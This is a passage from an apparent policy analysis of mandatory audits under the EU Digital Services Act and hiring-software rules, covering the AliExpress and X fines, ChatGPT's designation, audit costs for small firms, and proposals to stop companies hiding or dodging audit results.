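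The European Commission fined AliExpress for failing to assess and reduce the risk of illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods, according to its *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that AliExpress had 193 million European users the previous year, so the fine came to less than €3 per user. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said the Commission had given too little weight to the company's improvements, according to *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* (Corder, 2026).

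It is hard to see that the audits influenced any of this. In the first round, AliExpress's auditor gave no opinion on the duties that the European Commission later fined the company for breaching. Temu had published no audit report by December 2025. Under the Commission's rules for the audits, auditors' findings can inform supervision, and they may have done so privately, but the Commission's decisions rest on its own investigations. A regulator that wanted more from audits could commit to answering every negative conclusion within a fixed time, either with an order or with published reasons for not making one.

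The mandate will soon apply to ChatGPT, a major AI product. The Commission designated it as a very large search engine in August 2026, after OpenAI declared 159.1 million users in the EU, and the resulting duties begin at the end of December (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). The Commission is also reviewing the whole Act. Scott (2026) reports in *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* that the Commission opened a six-week consultation on 4 December.

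### Whether a clean audit shields a company

The Commission fined X within weeks of the publication of X's second audit, even though the audit contained no negative conclusion on any individual duty. A report without failures therefore doesn't stop a regulator from imposing a penalty. This partly answers the objection that a company can buy a favourable report from a mandatory audit and use it to avoid penalties. But X's auditor, BDO, had withheld its opinion on matters under investigation, so the case doesn't show what would happen if an auditor had approved the exact conduct that the regulator later punished.

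The law can settle how far an audit protects a company from liability. A presumption of reasonable care, like the one California dropped from SB 813, would give audited companies real protection. California's final rule is better because it lets courts consider an audit without being bound by it. An employer that commissioned a demanding audit and fixed the problems it found has behaved better than one that never checked, and a judge should be able to take that into account. The judge also needs to know what the audit left out, since finding no bias by sex or race is no defence to a claim of age discrimination.

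Preventing vendors from using an audit to deflect customers' doubts is harder. A vendor can advertise that it "passed" without mentioning that the auditor never saw the recruiters' decisions. A rule could require any advertisement that cites an audit to name the version tested, the period covered and the groups compared.

### Cost, small firms and abandoned tools

Another objection is that audits cost small firms the most. Published estimates are scarce and vary with what they include. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that the supplier of an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, would pay €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Most suppliers of systems on the high-risk list will assess themselves, so these figures are a poor guide to the price of an outside audit.

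Even a cheap audit, at €7,500, costs €75 per applicant for an employer with 100 applicants, compared with 15 cents for one with 50,000. The Digital Services Act avoids this problem by exempting every service with fewer than 45 million users. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026) notes that the Commission reaffirmed this threshold in November 2025. The threshold is based on users rather than income, so Wikipedia, which is run by a charity, needs a yearly audit just as Google does.

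An audit exemption for small employers would leave out many applicants scored by widely used hiring software. Counting applicants across all of a vendor's customers would be better. The vendor of a screener that scores 500,000 people a year would then have to pay for an audit, even if no single employer had more than 100 applicants.

Companies may also respond by dropping a tool or hiding a result, as some reportedly have in New York. Dropping an unfair tool helps only if recruiters are fairer without it, and a law that covers only software won't reveal whether they are. Requiring employers to record selection rates however they choose people would stop them from avoiding measurement by dropping a tool.

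To prevent companies from hiding results, a rule could require the auditor to register each audit with the regulator before starting and to file the report there whatever it concludes. A company could still cancel an audit halfway through, but the regulator would know and could ask why.
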